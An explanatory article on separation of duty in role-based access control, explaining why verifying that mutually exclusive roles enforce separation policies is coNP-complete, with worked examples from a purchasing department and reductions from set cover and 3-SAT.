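# Mutually exclusive roles and the difficulty of verifying separation-of-duty policies

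## Roles, permissions and separation of duty

Separation of duty is a security principle under which no one can complete a sensitive task alone. In a bank, for example, one employee initiates a payment and another must authorise it. Soldiers and bankers also call it the two-man rule. It is meant to make fraud require an accomplice and to give a colleague a chance to notice mistakes.

Computer systems usually implement separation of duty through roles. An administrator declares two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both, and the organisation relies on these exclusions to keep sensitive permissions with different people. Whether they do is a mathematical question about which permissions each person can acquire, and it is surprisingly hard to answer. Stating the question exactly requires some terms from access control and a few from the theory of computation.

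### Users, roles and permissions

A permission is the right to perform one operation, such as authorising a payment, changing a file or calling a software tool. A role is a named bundle of permissions that users receive when they become members. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, described this arrangement for civilian organisations and gave it its lasting name, role-based access control (RBAC). Their examples of roles in a bank are teller, loan officer and accountant. Roles mainly simplify administration. Tellers join and leave more often than their permissions change, so an administrator who has set up the role once only has to add and remove members.

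Roles can also form a hierarchy, where members of a senior role are also members of its junior roles, and a senior role has the permissions of its junior roles. In a hospital example from the same paper, Doctor is senior to Intern, and Intern is senior to Healer. A member of Doctor can therefore do everything that Intern and Healer allow, and a member of Intern can do everything that Healer allows.

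Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, write the whole condition of such a system as three relations, each of them simply a set of pairs:

- UA, the user assignment, pairs users with roles: (Dana, Doctor).
- PA, the permission assignment, pairs roles with permissions: (Doctor, prescribe medicine).
- RH, the role hierarchy, pairs senior roles with junior ones: (Doctor, Intern).

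Dana is a member of the roles that UA gives her and of every role that a chain of RH pairs leads down to from those roles. She has all the permissions that PA attaches to any of these roles. In the rest of the definitions, membership always includes inherited roles.

Li and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that permissions are opaque and unrelated, so that holding some permissions never yields another. This is reasonable for "order goods" and "authorise payment", but less obviously so for software tools, where the output of one can be the input to another.

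*Role Based Access Control* (2003), the American National Standards Institute's draft of the standard, also simplifies users by defining them as human beings, though it says the concept could be extended to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". The three relations are the same under either definition.

### From two keys to a condition on users

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) introduced the principle to the computer security literature as "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Once the lock is shut, different people can keep the keys, so no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. The paper lists least privilege, the rule that every program and user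 should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, as a separate design principle, but people have confused the two ever since.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial security applied the idea to business procedures instead of locks. A computer cannot directly verify that the goods in its records are in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore proposed splitting an operation, such as purchasing, into parts and having a different person carry out each one, so that observations by several people keep the records consistent with reality. Ferraiolo and Kuhn then stated the requirement in a form that a role-based system can use, which is that for particular sets of transactions, no individual may be able to execute every transaction in the set.

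In 1997 Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, turned this into a formal safety condition. Write C[t] for the set of privileges that task t needs. The condition is that, for every task t that calls for separation and every user u,

C[t] ⊈ the union of the privileges of all roles that u belongs to.

Under this condition, no user may hold the privileges (Kuhn's term for permissions) for every step, however the user obtained them. Roles appear in the condition only as a way to obtain privileges.

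Making two roles mutually exclusive can fail to keep their privileges apart, because other roles may grant the same privileges. Kuhn gave an example in which roles P and Q exclude each other, and Q carries privileges b and c. Role R also carries b, and role S carries c. A member of P who joins R and S therefore gets all of Q's privileges without violating any exclusion.

Kuhn also found a set of rules that closes this gap. The safety condition holds if the organisation divides the privileges of a task among mutually exclusive roles, applies the exclusions when it assigns people to roles, and lets no privilege of an excluded role appear in any other role. This is because each privilege is then available through only one role, and the exclusions prevent anyone from joining all the roles that the task requires. But the rules are strict, since real organisations reuse permissions across roles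 all the time. And as Li and colleagues point out, Kuhn's theorem concerns the strength of a kind of mechanism. It doesn't help an administrator decide whether the particular exclusions already in place, over roles that do share permissions, are good enough.

### The policy and the constraint

Kuhn's condition concerns one user at a time. Li and colleagues generalise it to groups. A separation policy, which they call a k-n SSoD policy (for static separation of duty), has the form

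ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, with 1 < k ≤ n.

The p's are the n permissions that a sensitive task needs, and the policy is that no k−1 users together hold all of them. Setting k = 2 gives Kuhn's condition. With k = 1 the policy would restrict nothing, and k cannot usefully exceed n, because if every permission has a holder, n users are always enough to hold them all.

Take a task with three permissions, to initiate a payment, to authorise it and to reconcile the account afterwards. The policy

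ssod⟨{initiate, authorise, reconcile}, 2⟩

forbids one person from holding all three, though somebody may hold two. Raising k to 3 changes more than it seems to. Now no two people may cover the set between them, so a person with two of the permissions is already a violation as soon as anybody holds the third. If the task is to remain possible at all, each person can have at most one.

An exclusion constraint looks similar on paper. Li and colleagues call it a t-m SMER constraint, for statically mutually exclusive roles, and write it

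smer⟨{r₁, …, rₘ}, t⟩, with 1 < t ≤ m.

Here the r's are roles, and the rule is that no user may belong to t or more of them. The commonest case is the pairwise exclusion, with two roles of which a user may hold only one. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, the proposal from which the American standard grew, give the example of Billing Clerk and Accounts Receivable Clerk, which in this notation is

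smer⟨{Billing Clerk, Accounts Receivable Clerk}, 2⟩.

A looser rule in the same document bars anyone from holding three of the four roles in a purchasing function (m = 4, t = 3). Such rules also apply through role hierarchies. If Accounts Receivable Supervisor is senior to Accounts Receivable Clerk, every supervisor counts as a clerk and so cannot be a Billing Clerk either. A careless exclusion can even make a senior role impossible for anyone to hold. Exclusion constraints are compatible with a hierarchy if they leave every role in it open to at least one user.

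A separation policy concerns permissions and groups of people, while an exclusion constraint concerns the roles each person holds individually. The policy is a goal that an organisation can have whether it manages access with roles, paper forms or physical keys. The constraint is a mechanism that has meaning only in a role-based system, and whether it achieves the goal depends on which permissions the roles carry.

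Whether mutually exclusive roles enforce a separation-of-duty policy depends on which permissions each role carries. Suppose a hypothetical payments office has the policy ssod⟨{initiate, authorise}, 2⟩, which forbids any one user from holding both permissions. Only the role Initiator carries the first permission, only Authoriser carries the second, and the two roles exclude each other. A user would need both roles to hold both permissions, so the exclusion enforces the policy. An administrator then creates a third role, Holiday Cover, and gives it both permissions to cover absences. Any member of Holiday Cover can now initiate and authorise a payment, even though everyone still obeys the exclusion. Adding more exclusions would not help as long as Holiday Cover is unrelated to other roles in the hierarchy, because exclusion constraints can only forbid combinations of two or more roles, and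 this user has only one.

### How the standard blurs the two

The usual terminology obscures this difference. In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn kept the goal and the mechanism separate. They stated the requirement in terms of transactions, then mentioned exclusive roles as a way to implement it. According to Li and colleagues, a 1995 follow-up paper by the same two researchers and a co-author defined "static separation of duty" as the rule that a user may not join a role that excludes one the user already has. The standard adopted that usage.

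| Plain term | Li and colleagues | ANSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation policy | k-n SSoD policy | no formal counterpart |
| Exclusion constraint | t-m SMER constraint | Static Separation of Duty (SSD) relation |
| Exclusion within one session | DMER constraint | Dynamic Separation of Duty (DSD) relation |

The ANSI standard introduces separation of duty by its goal, which is that fraud and major errors should require deliberate collusion. It then formally defines static separation of duty as a set of roles and a number, with the condition that no user has that many roles from the set. The definition does not mention permissions, so a system can conform to it even if one role lets a single employee perform the whole task. The standard refers to "higher-level organizational Separation of Duty policies" that the constraints are there to protect, but it provides no way to specify such a policy.

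Li and colleagues see two practical dangers in the naming. People may declare exclusions without recording their purpose, so nobody can later tell whether the exclusions suffice. Or the purpose may be clear at first, but then the permissions of the roles change, as with Holiday Cover, and the old exclusions stop achieving that purpose without anyone noticing.

### Histories and sessions

Separation policies and exclusion constraints are both static because they limit the roles or permissions a person may hold, regardless of what that person has done. A history-based rule restricts what a person may do based on a record of who performed which step on each item. Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* describes a version in which a supervisor may verify one invoice and authorise payment on another, but may not do both for the same invoice. This approach is more flexible,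 but it requires keeping a record for every item.

Static rules can allow violations that a record of past actions would reveal. Suppose Bob initiates a payment, then loses the Initiator role and gains the Authoriser role the next day. He has never held both permissions at once, but he can approve his own payment. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished items before revoking a permission, or keeping a history for only those items.

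A third kind of rule limits which of their roles a user may activate in one session, or period of work. The same person may be a member of both Initiator and Authoriser but may not have both active together. ANSI calls this dynamic separation of duty, but it is much weaker than a history, despite what the name suggests. Every session belongs to exactly one user, so a task that needs two people always spans more than one session. One user can log in as Initiator, enter the payment, log out, then log in again as Authoriser and approve it, all without breaking the rule. Kuhn's result has the same limit, because exclusion at run time secures the safety condition only within a single session. He thought it could suit organisations too small to divide privileges rigidly, with auditors checking afterwards that the duties had stayed separate.

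Session limits are still useful. In the standard's example, a user who is both Cashier and Cashier Supervisor must drop the Cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor. Ferraiolo and colleagues rightly justify this rule by least privilege. It does not involve a second person, but it reduces the power a user has at any one moment, and so the damage a mistake can do.

### P, NP, coNP and SAT

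Li and colleagues proved that checking whether exclusion constraints enforce a separation-of-duty policy is coNP-complete, even when the constraints exclude only pairs of roles and the policy limits only what any one person can do alone. The term coNP-complete comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the lists of users, roles, permissions and constraints.

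A problem is in P if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list of names is an example. Computer scientists treat such problems as tractable, though a method can still be slow if the power is high.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long that evidence takes to find. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. A finished colouring is the evidence, and a computer can check it by comparing the colours on either side of each border.

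In a coNP problem, the "no" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. An example is the reverse of the map question, which asks whether every way of colouring the map with three colours gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. One colouring in which all neighbours differ proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" has no such obvious short evidence, because it is a claim about all colourings. Many security questions have this form, such as whether a system is free of attacks, where a single attack is short evidence for "no".

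SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, setting a to true and b to false makes (a or b) and (not a or not b) true, but no assignment makes a and (not a) true.

A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, quickly and without changing the answer. For example, colouring a map with three colours reduces to SAT. Each country gets three variables, one per colour, and the clause "red or green or blue". Each border gets one clause per colour, such as "France is not red or Spain is not red". Some assignment makes all the clauses true exactly when the map has a three-colouring, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for colouring maps. It also follows that if colouring is hard, SAT must be at least as hard. Hardness proofs use this second implication by translating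 a problem already known to be hard into the new one.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. SAT is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a map can be three-coloured. A problem is coNP-complete exactly when the problem with "yes" and "no" swapped is NP-complete, so deciding whether a map cannot be three-coloured is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would put all of NP and coNP in P. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

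Completeness means that no method is fast on every input unless P = NP. It does not establish how hard a real organisation's inputs are, and SAT solvers solve many large instances quickly.

### Safe today, or safe from now on

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that it is harder to determine who could gain access to a file than who has access now. Their example was "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the access list or can change it, or can change the rule about who may change it, and so on. Separation of duty raises versions of both questions.

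The safety check determines whether the system satisfies the separation policy under its current UA, PA and RH. The result is guaranteed only until someone changes a role. The system satisfies ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩ if no group of k−1 users together holds all n permissions.

Enforcement verification leaves the present users out of the picture. It takes the permissions of the roles, the hierarchy and the exclusion constraints, and asks whether the following is true:

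for every possible UA, if UA obeys all the exclusion constraints, then the system satisfies the separation policy.

If the role exclusions are enough to enforce the separation-of-duty policy, an administrator who adds people or changes their roles only has to count each person's roles to check that no exclusion is broken. This guarantee lasts until someone changes the role hierarchy, the exclusions or a role's permissions.

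Neither answer implies the other. Suppose that in the payments office after August, Ana is an Initiator, Ben is an Authoriser and Holiday Cover has no members yet. Today's assignment is safe, but the exclusions fail verification because an administrator could add Ana to Holiday Cover tomorrow without breaking any of them. The reverse could have happened before August, when the exclusion between Initiator and Authoriser was sufficient. If Carla had received both roles before anyone declared that exclusion, and nobody had checked existing assignments afterwards, the rules would have passed verification while Carla could still initiate and authorise payments on her own.

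## A purchasing department: checking whether too few people hold every permission

Li and colleagues try out their definitions on a purchasing department, using steps from Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper. Buying something takes four steps, each with its own permission:

- order: place the order and record its details
- invoice: record the supplier's invoice and check it against the order
- goods: check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice
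- payment: authorise payment against the invoice

The department doesn't want to pay for something nobody ordered, or for goods that differ from the order or the invoice. It could insist on a different person for each step, but that may be stricter than necessary. It may be fine, for instance, for the person who placed an order to record the invoice as well. Li and colleagues therefore suggest two policies:

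ssod⟨{order, invoice, goods, payment}, 3⟩

ssod⟨{order, payment}, 2⟩

The three-person policy requires at least three people to complete a purchase. The order-and-payment policy prevents anyone from both ordering goods and paying for them. The department needs both policies because it can satisfy either one while violating the other. If one person holds the order and payment permissions, another holds invoice and a third holds goods, a purchase takes three people, but one of them can pay for their own orders. If one person holds order, invoice and goods and a colleague holds payment, nobody can both order and pay, but two people can complete a purchase.

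Five working roles carry the permissions, and the department has three employees:

| Role | Permission | Member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | order | Carl |
| Quality | order | Bob |
| Warehouse | goods | Alice |
| Accounting | invoice | Bob |
| Finance | payment | Alice |

All five roles are senior to a role called Employee, which carries none of the four permissions.

Alice therefore holds goods and payment, Bob holds order and invoice, and Carl holds only order. This satisfies the order-and-payment policy but violates the three-person policy, because Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions. Carl doesn't change this, since the policy is about the smallest group that could complete a purchase, however many people usually take part. Removing Bob from Quality is one way to fix the assignment, because Carl is then the only person who can order and a purchase needs all three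 employees.

### The reduction from set cover

With three employees, there are only three pairs to examine. In general, the safety check must determine whether any k−1 users together hold all n permissions, a problem that Li and colleagues proved is coNP-complete.

The problem is in coNP because there is short evidence whenever a system is unsafe, namely the names of k−1 users who together hold every permission in the policy. A computer can check this evidence quickly by merging the users' permissions and comparing the result with the policy. In the purchasing department, the evidence is "Alice and Bob".

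To prove that the check is also hard, Li and colleagues translate set cover into it. Set cover is an NP-complete problem that starts with a finite set of elements, a list of subsets and a budget B. The question is whether some B of the subsets together contain every element. Suppose a broadcaster wants to reach six towns and can afford two radio masts. There are three possible sites:

- North reaches towns 1, 2 and 3.
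- South reaches towns 4, 5 and 6.
- Central reaches towns 2, 3, 5 and 6.

The answer is "yes", because North and South reach every town. The translation goes as follows:

1. Each element becomes a permission, and gets a role that carries only that permission. The towns become p₁ to p₆, with roles r₁ to r₆.
2. Each subset becomes a user who joins the roles for its elements. A user called North joins r₁, r₂ and r₃, and so on.
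3. The policy lists all the permissions and sets k to B + 1. Here it is ssod⟨{p₁, …, p₆}, 3⟩.

Two users hold all six permissions exactly when two masts reach all six towns. The North and South masts do, so the system violates the policy. The same translation works for any set cover problem with a budget below the number of elements. (If the budget is at least that large, the problem is trivial, because any cover needs at most one subset per element.) A fast safety check would therefore give a fast method for set cover. So recognising unsafe systems is NP-complete, and the safety check, which reverses the "yes" and "no" answers, is coNP-complete.

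The masts also show that a natural shortcut can overcount the users needed to cover every permission. The shortcut starts with the user who has the most permissions, then keeps adding whoever supplies the most missing ones. An auditor using it would start with Central, which has four permissions, more than anyone else. Supplying the missing p₁ and p₄ then takes both North and South. The auditor would count three users and approve a system in which two are enough.

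The construction contains no role hierarchy, and no two roles share a permission, so neither hierarchies nor shared permissions cause the difficulty. Chen and Crampton (2009), in *Set Covering Problems in Role-Based Access Control*, note that an algorithm can flatten any hierarchy in polynomial time by following its links and recording each inherited membership and permission directly. In the purchasing department, this would make Alice, Bob and Carl direct members of Employee and change nothing that matters to the policies.

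The difficulty remains even without roles. Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant (2016), in *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control*, study a system that just lists which resources each user can access. They ask whether an organisation can still form capable teams when some people are absent, for example after a natural disaster. In the simplest case, with nobody absent and one team to find, the problem is whether at most t users can together access everything on a list. This is set cover again. With t = k−1 it is also the opposite of the safety check, because a team that small with access to everything is good for resilience but violates the separation policy.

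Starting from a system known to be safe and checking only what changes saves an administrator only a little work, as Li and colleagues showed in the 2004 version of their paper. When a user gains a role, any new violation must involve that user, so the administrator has to check whether k−2 others together hold all the permissions that user lacks. This is the same problem with k reduced by one, and it is still coNP-complete. Suppose Bob has left Quality and then rejoins it. He now holds order and invoice, so the administrator has to check whether any one colleague holds both goods and payment, and Alice does.

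### When the safety check is fast

For k = 2, the check goes through the users once, testing whether any one user's permissions include every permission in the policy. Li and colleagues give a worst-case time of O(Nᵤ(Nᵣ + Nₚ)), where Nᵤ, Nᵣ and Nₚ are the numbers of users, roles and permissions.

For larger k, the straightforward method is to try every group of k−1 users. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 users, the number of groups rises quickly:

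| k | Users in each group | Groups to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 499,500 |
| 4 | 3 | 166,167,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 41,417,124,750 |

Li and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial in the numbers of users and roles and exponential "only in k". The method is polynomial for any fixed k, but the power of the user count grows with k. Doubling the number of users doubles the work when k = 2 and multiplies it by about 16 when k = 5. This growth may be unavoidable. Crampton and colleagues observe that the problem is W[2]-hard in the size of the team, so no method can keep the power fixed as k grows unless a conjecture that complexity theorists widely believed in 2016 is false.

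The check is also fast when the task needs few permissions, even if k is large. In *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, Wang and Li (2007) shorten the list of users before searching for groups. They drop anyone who has none of the task's permissions. They also drop anyone whose relevant permissions are all held by another user still on the list, because that user can always take the dropped person's place in a group. In the purchasing department, they would drop Carl because Bob can also order. With four permissions, at most six users can remain, however large the company is, because among any seven different sets of these permissions, one contains another. That leaves at most 15 pairs to try for the three-person policy. The method also handles policies that require particular qualifications, but then it drops one user in favor of another only if the one who stays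 meets no requirement that the dropped user fails. Otherwise the search could miss a violation.

Crampton and colleagues adapt a different method from set cover, which builds up its answer in a table. For the safety check, the table can have one entry for each subset S of the task's permissions, recording the fewest users found so far who together hold everything in S. At the start the entry for the empty set is 0 and all the others are infinite. The method then takes the users one at a time and, for each user u, updates every entry by the rule

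fewest(S) = min(fewest(S), 1 + fewest(S without u's permissions)).

With Alice, the entry for {goods, payment} becomes 1. Bob is next, and he holds order and invoice. Removing these from the full set of four permissions leaves {goods, payment}, so the entry for the full set becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The policy requires at least three, so the system violates it.

A task with n permissions has 2ⁿ subsets, so 1,000 users and four permissions take 16,000 updates, whatever k is. Crampton and colleagues argued that their method's running time was essentially the best possible, relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Much faster methods may therefore exist. The refutation changes little in practice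 so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The coNP-completeness proof never used the hypothesis, so it is unaffected.

The safety check is therefore slow only when a task has many permissions and the policy also requires a large group.

### Checking one person at a time

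Instead of repeating the safety check after every change, the department can declare exclusion constraints and test those. Li and colleagues give three:

smer⟨{Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 2⟩

smer⟨{Engineering, Finance}, 2⟩

smer⟨{Quality, Finance}, 2⟩

Each one forbids anyone from holding two of the roles it lists. To test them, a computer works out all of a user's roles, including inherited ones, and counts how many appear in each constraint. For the original assignment the counts are:

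| Roles in the constraint | Alice | Bob | Carl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse, Accounting, Finance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineering, Finance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality, Finance | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A count of 2 is a violation. Alice is in both Warehouse and Finance, so the test rejects the assignment.

This test takes polynomial time because it checks users one at a time rather than in groups. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of users times the number of roles times the number of constraints. Checking 1,000 users against these three constraints takes 3,000 counts, and when one person gains a role, only three new counts are needed.

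A fast test is useful only if the constraints really enforce the policies. Here a short argument shows that they do. For the three-person policy, take any group of people who together hold all four permissions:

1. Someone in the group holds goods. Only Warehouse carries that permission, so this person is in Warehouse.
2. For the same reason, someone in the group is in Accounting, which alone carries invoice, and someone is in Finance, which alone carries payment.
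3. Nobody may hold two of these three roles, so these are three different people.

The group therefore has at least three members, whoever places the order.

The order-and-payment policy holds because no one can have both permissions. Payment requires the Finance role, order requires Engineering or Quality, and a member of Finance can't hold either of those roles. Both exclusions are necessary. Without the exclusion between Quality and Finance, for example, a quality inspector could join Finance, then order goods and pay for them.

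The argument holds for every possible assignment of people to these roles, so it is a small example of enforcement verification by hand. The argument is short because few roles carry each permission. In general, enforcement verification is also coNP-complete.

The constraints are also stricter than the policies. Together, the constraints prevent anyone in Finance from holding any of the other four working roles. The repaired assignment, in which Bob has left Quality, satisfies both policies because a purchase needs all three employees and nobody can both order and pay. But Alice is still in Warehouse and Finance, so the constraints reject it. The department would have to hire someone else for Finance or move one of its employees there. Wang and Li cite this loss of flexibility as a reason to keep studying direct safety checks, even though these checks are harder to compute.

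### How Bob can pay for his own order

Earlier, Bob changed roles and then approved his own payment without breaking any static rule. The same can happen with a purchase, the example Li and colleagues use.

Suppose the department has hired Erin for Finance, so that Alice works only in Warehouse. Bob is in Quality and Accounting, which the constraints allow, and Carl is in Engineering. The week goes like this:

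1. On Monday, Bob orders some laptops.
2. On Wednesday, he records the invoice and checks it against his order.
3. On Thursday, he moves to Finance. The constraints require him to give up Quality and Accounting, so an administrator removes those roles before adding the new one.
4. On Friday, Alice confirms that the laptops have arrived, and Bob authorises the payment.

The assignment satisfies all the constraints, and therefore both policies, throughout the week. But Bob has paid for his own order, and two people have completed a purchase that should have required three.

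The department could prevent this by clearing unfinished purchases before revoking a permission. But it would have to cancel the laptop order before Bob left Quality, and somebody else would have to place it again. In the 2004 version of their paper, Li and colleagues instead suggest waiting until a person has no unfinished purchases before giving that person a new permission. The order could then go ahead, but Bob could not join Finance until somebody had paid for the laptops, which might take months if the supplier is slow.

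Keeping a history for the affected purchases seems the least disruptive choice, because Bob can move on Thursday and the laptop order can continue. Wang and Li describe a system that uses such a history before each step to check whether the purchase can still end with a group that satisfies the policy, counting everyone who has already worked on it and the person who wants to do the next step. By Friday, Bob and Alice have done everything except authorise the payment. The system won't let Bob authorise it, because only two people would then have taken part, but it will let Erin, who would be the third.

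## Pairwise exclusions and a rule about one person: why verification is hard

The purchasing department could verify its exclusion constraints by hand because most of its permissions belong to a single role. When several roles carry each permission, there are many more combinations to rule out. In symbols, Li and colleagues write the question of enforcement verification as

for every UA ⊂ U × R: if ⟨UA, PA, RH⟩ satisfies C, then ⟨UA, PA, RH⟩ is safe with respect to E.

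C is the set of exclusion constraints, E is the set of separation policies and R is the set of all possible roles. U is the infinite set of all possible users, including people the organisation has not hired yet, so a computer can't go through the assignments one at a time.

### A counterexample needs only k−1 people

It is enough to check assignments with only k−1 users. If the constraints fail to enforce a policy, some assignment obeys every constraint while k−1 of its users together hold all n permissions. Deleting everyone else from that assignment leaves the violation in place and cannot break a constraint, because each constraint only limits how many roles one person holds.

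The same reasoning removes most of the remaining roles. The group needs only one role for each permission, so a counterexample needs at most n user-role pairs. A computer can check a counterexample in polynomial time by adding the inherited roles, counting each person's roles against the constraints and merging the permissions. Enforcement verification is therefore in coNP.

When k = 2, a counterexample is a single person who has every permission in the policy, and it doesn't matter which person. The exclusions therefore enforce the policy for every user assignment exactly when no set of roles that one person may hold gives them all of those permissions.

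### Choosing one role for each permission

The policy ssod⟨{p₁, p₂}, 2⟩ forbids any one person from holding both p₁ and p₂. In this example, roles a, b and c each carry p₁, roles d, e and f each carry p₂, and there is no hierarchy. Anyone who holds both permissions must have at least one role from each group, and there are nine such pairs of roles. Making all nine pairs mutually exclusive enforces the policy for every assignment. But if the administrator forgets the exclusion between c and f, one person can hold those two roles and get both permissions.

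With two permissions, an administrator only has to look for a missing pair. With three, a missing pair may be harmless. Suppose roles g, h and i carry a third permission, p₃, and the policy forbids any one person from holding all three. Every two roles from different groups exclude each other, except for these pairs:

- c and f, which together give p₁ and p₂
- b and g, which together give p₁ and p₃
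- e and h, which together give p₂ and p₃

One person can therefore hold any two of the permissions, but nobody can hold all three. Holding all three would take one role from each group, with no exclusion between any two of those roles. The only way to combine p₁ and p₂ is through c and f, and c excludes every role that carries p₃. The exclusions enforce the policy even though three are missing, and checking each pair separately could not have shown this.

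With n permissions and three roles for each, there are 3ⁿ ways to choose one role per permission. For 20 permissions, the administrator's list has only 60 roles and at most 1,770 pairwise exclusions, but there are about 3.5 billion ways to choose. For 40 permissions, there are about 12 quintillion.

Li and colleagues proved that enforcement verification is coNP-complete even when every constraint is a pairwise exclusion and the policy only limits what one person can hold. They call this case "arguably the simplest verification problem", and it is also the most common in practice.

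### Turning formulas into roles

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Like SAT, 3-SAT is NP-complete.

A clause such as "x or y or not z" does not translate directly into access control. Joining x or joining y could each give someone a permission, but staying out of z could not. Li and colleagues therefore first rewrite the formula so that every clause has either three plain variables or two negated ones. They call this special case monotone 3-2-SAT. The rewriting replaces "not z" with a new variable w and adds a short clause:

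(x or y or not z) becomes (x or y or w) and (not w or not z).

The short clause allows w to be true only when z is false, so whenever w makes the long clause true, "not z" would have made it true too. Conversely, any solution of the original formula also solves the new one if w is set to the opposite of z. Each original clause needs at most three new variables and three short clauses, so the formula grows only by a constant factor. Monotone 3-2-SAT is therefore also NP-complete.

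A formula in this form translates directly into roles, permissions and exclusions:

| In the formula | In the access control system |
| --- | --- |
| A variable v | A role v |
| v is true | The person is a member of v |
| The clause "u or v or w" | A permission that the roles u, v and w carry |
| The clause "not u or not v" | A pairwise exclusion between u and v |

The policy forbids any one person from holding all of the permissions. Each permission corresponds to a three-variable clause in the formula and each exclusion to a two-variable clause, so someone who holds every permission without breaking an exclusion makes every clause true. Conversely, any solution of the formula describes such a person. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the exclusions fail to enforce the policy.

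For example, start with the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c),

which is true when at least one variable is true and at least one is false. Rewriting it with new variables d, e and f gives

(a or b or c) and (d or e or f) and (not a or not d) and (not b or not e) and (not c or not f).

The translation produces the same six roles and two permissions as before, but only three exclusions: a–d, b–e and c–f. A person who joins a and e holds both permissions without violating any exclusion. This corresponds to setting a to true and b and c to false in the original formula, which satisfies both clauses.

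Anyone with a fast verification method could thus solve 3-SAT quickly by translating the formula, verifying the exclusions and reversing the answer. Verification is therefore at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Since it is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete.

The difficulty comes from the combination of shared permissions and exclusions. Without exclusions, one person could join every role, and if each permission belonged to only one role, there would be no choice about which role to get it from. The construction has no role hierarchy, so the problem is hard even without one.

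### Why the result surprised its authors

Li and colleagues call the theorem "quite surprising" because, as they explain in the 2004 version of their paper, the safety check is fast for a policy about one person.

Exclusion constraints are always fast to test, which had made them seem the more efficient approach. For the simplest and most common policies, however, it is hard to verify that the exclusions actually enforce the policy. Li and colleagues wrote that this "casts doubts" on an approach the field had used for years without question.

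The result is less strange given how many sets of roles each check has to consider. In a company with 1,000 users, the safety check looks only at the sets that users currently have, of which there are at most 1,000. Verification has to consider every set that the exclusions would allow a user to have. With 60 roles, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sets, more than a quintillion, before the exclusions rule any out.

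Li and colleagues prefer the direct check when k is small, judging by complexity alone. That seems right for an organisation whose policies all concern one person and whose software can run the check before each change. It has little need for exclusions to enforce those policies, though it may want them for other reasons. If the software supports only exclusions, the organisation has to use them and verify that they enforce its policies.

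### Translating verification into SAT

The hardness proof translates formulas into roles. Li and colleagues also give a translation in the other direction, which lets an administrator use a SAT solver for the verification.

For k = 2, the formula describes one hypothetical person who is trying to get every permission in the policy. Each role has a variable, which is true if this person is a member. There are three kinds of clause:

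- For each permission in the policy, "r₁ or r₂ or … or rₗ", where these are all the roles that PA pairs with the permission. The person must be in at least one of them.
- For each constraint that forbids holding all of r₁ to rₜ, "not r₁ or not r₂ or … or not rₜ". The person must be outside at least one of them.
- For each pair in RH, "not senior or junior". If the person is in the senior role, the person is also in the junior one.

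The exclusions enforce the policy exactly when the formula has no solution. If it has one, the variables set to true correspond to the roles of a person who could violate the policy.

The purchasing department's order-and-payment policy gives the following formula, leaving out some clauses that do not affect the answer:

(Engineering or Quality) and Finance and (not Engineering or not Finance) and (not Quality or not Finance).

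Finance must be true, so the last two clauses make Engineering and Quality false, and the first clause fails. The formula therefore has no solution, as the earlier argument by hand showed. If the administrator deletes the exclusion between Quality and Finance, the formula has a solution in which both are true.

The hierarchy clauses prevent false alarms. Suppose the department creates a Treasurer role, senior to Finance, and gives it the payment permission as well. None of the exclusions mentions Treasurer. Without the clause "not Treasurer or Finance", a solver could report that someone in both Quality and Treasurer can order and pay. But every Treasurer is a member of Finance, which excludes Quality, so no such person can exist. Omitting a hierarchy clause cannot hide a real violation, because removing a clause never removes a solution.

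Exclusions that pass this test may still be incompatible with the hierarchy, so *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty* (Chen and Li, 2006) makes compatibility a separate requirement.

The translation assumes that each constraint forbids holding all of its listed roles, so other constraints need rewriting first. The department's rule against holding two of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance becomes three pairwise exclusions. A rule against holding three of four purchasing roles becomes four constraints, one for each group of three. In general, a t-m constraint becomes one constraint for every group of t roles out of the m, and this number can grow very quickly. A rule against holding ten of 20 roles would become 184,756 constraints. For t = 2, the number grows only with the square of m. Encodings that use extra variables to count a person's roles avoid the rapid growth.

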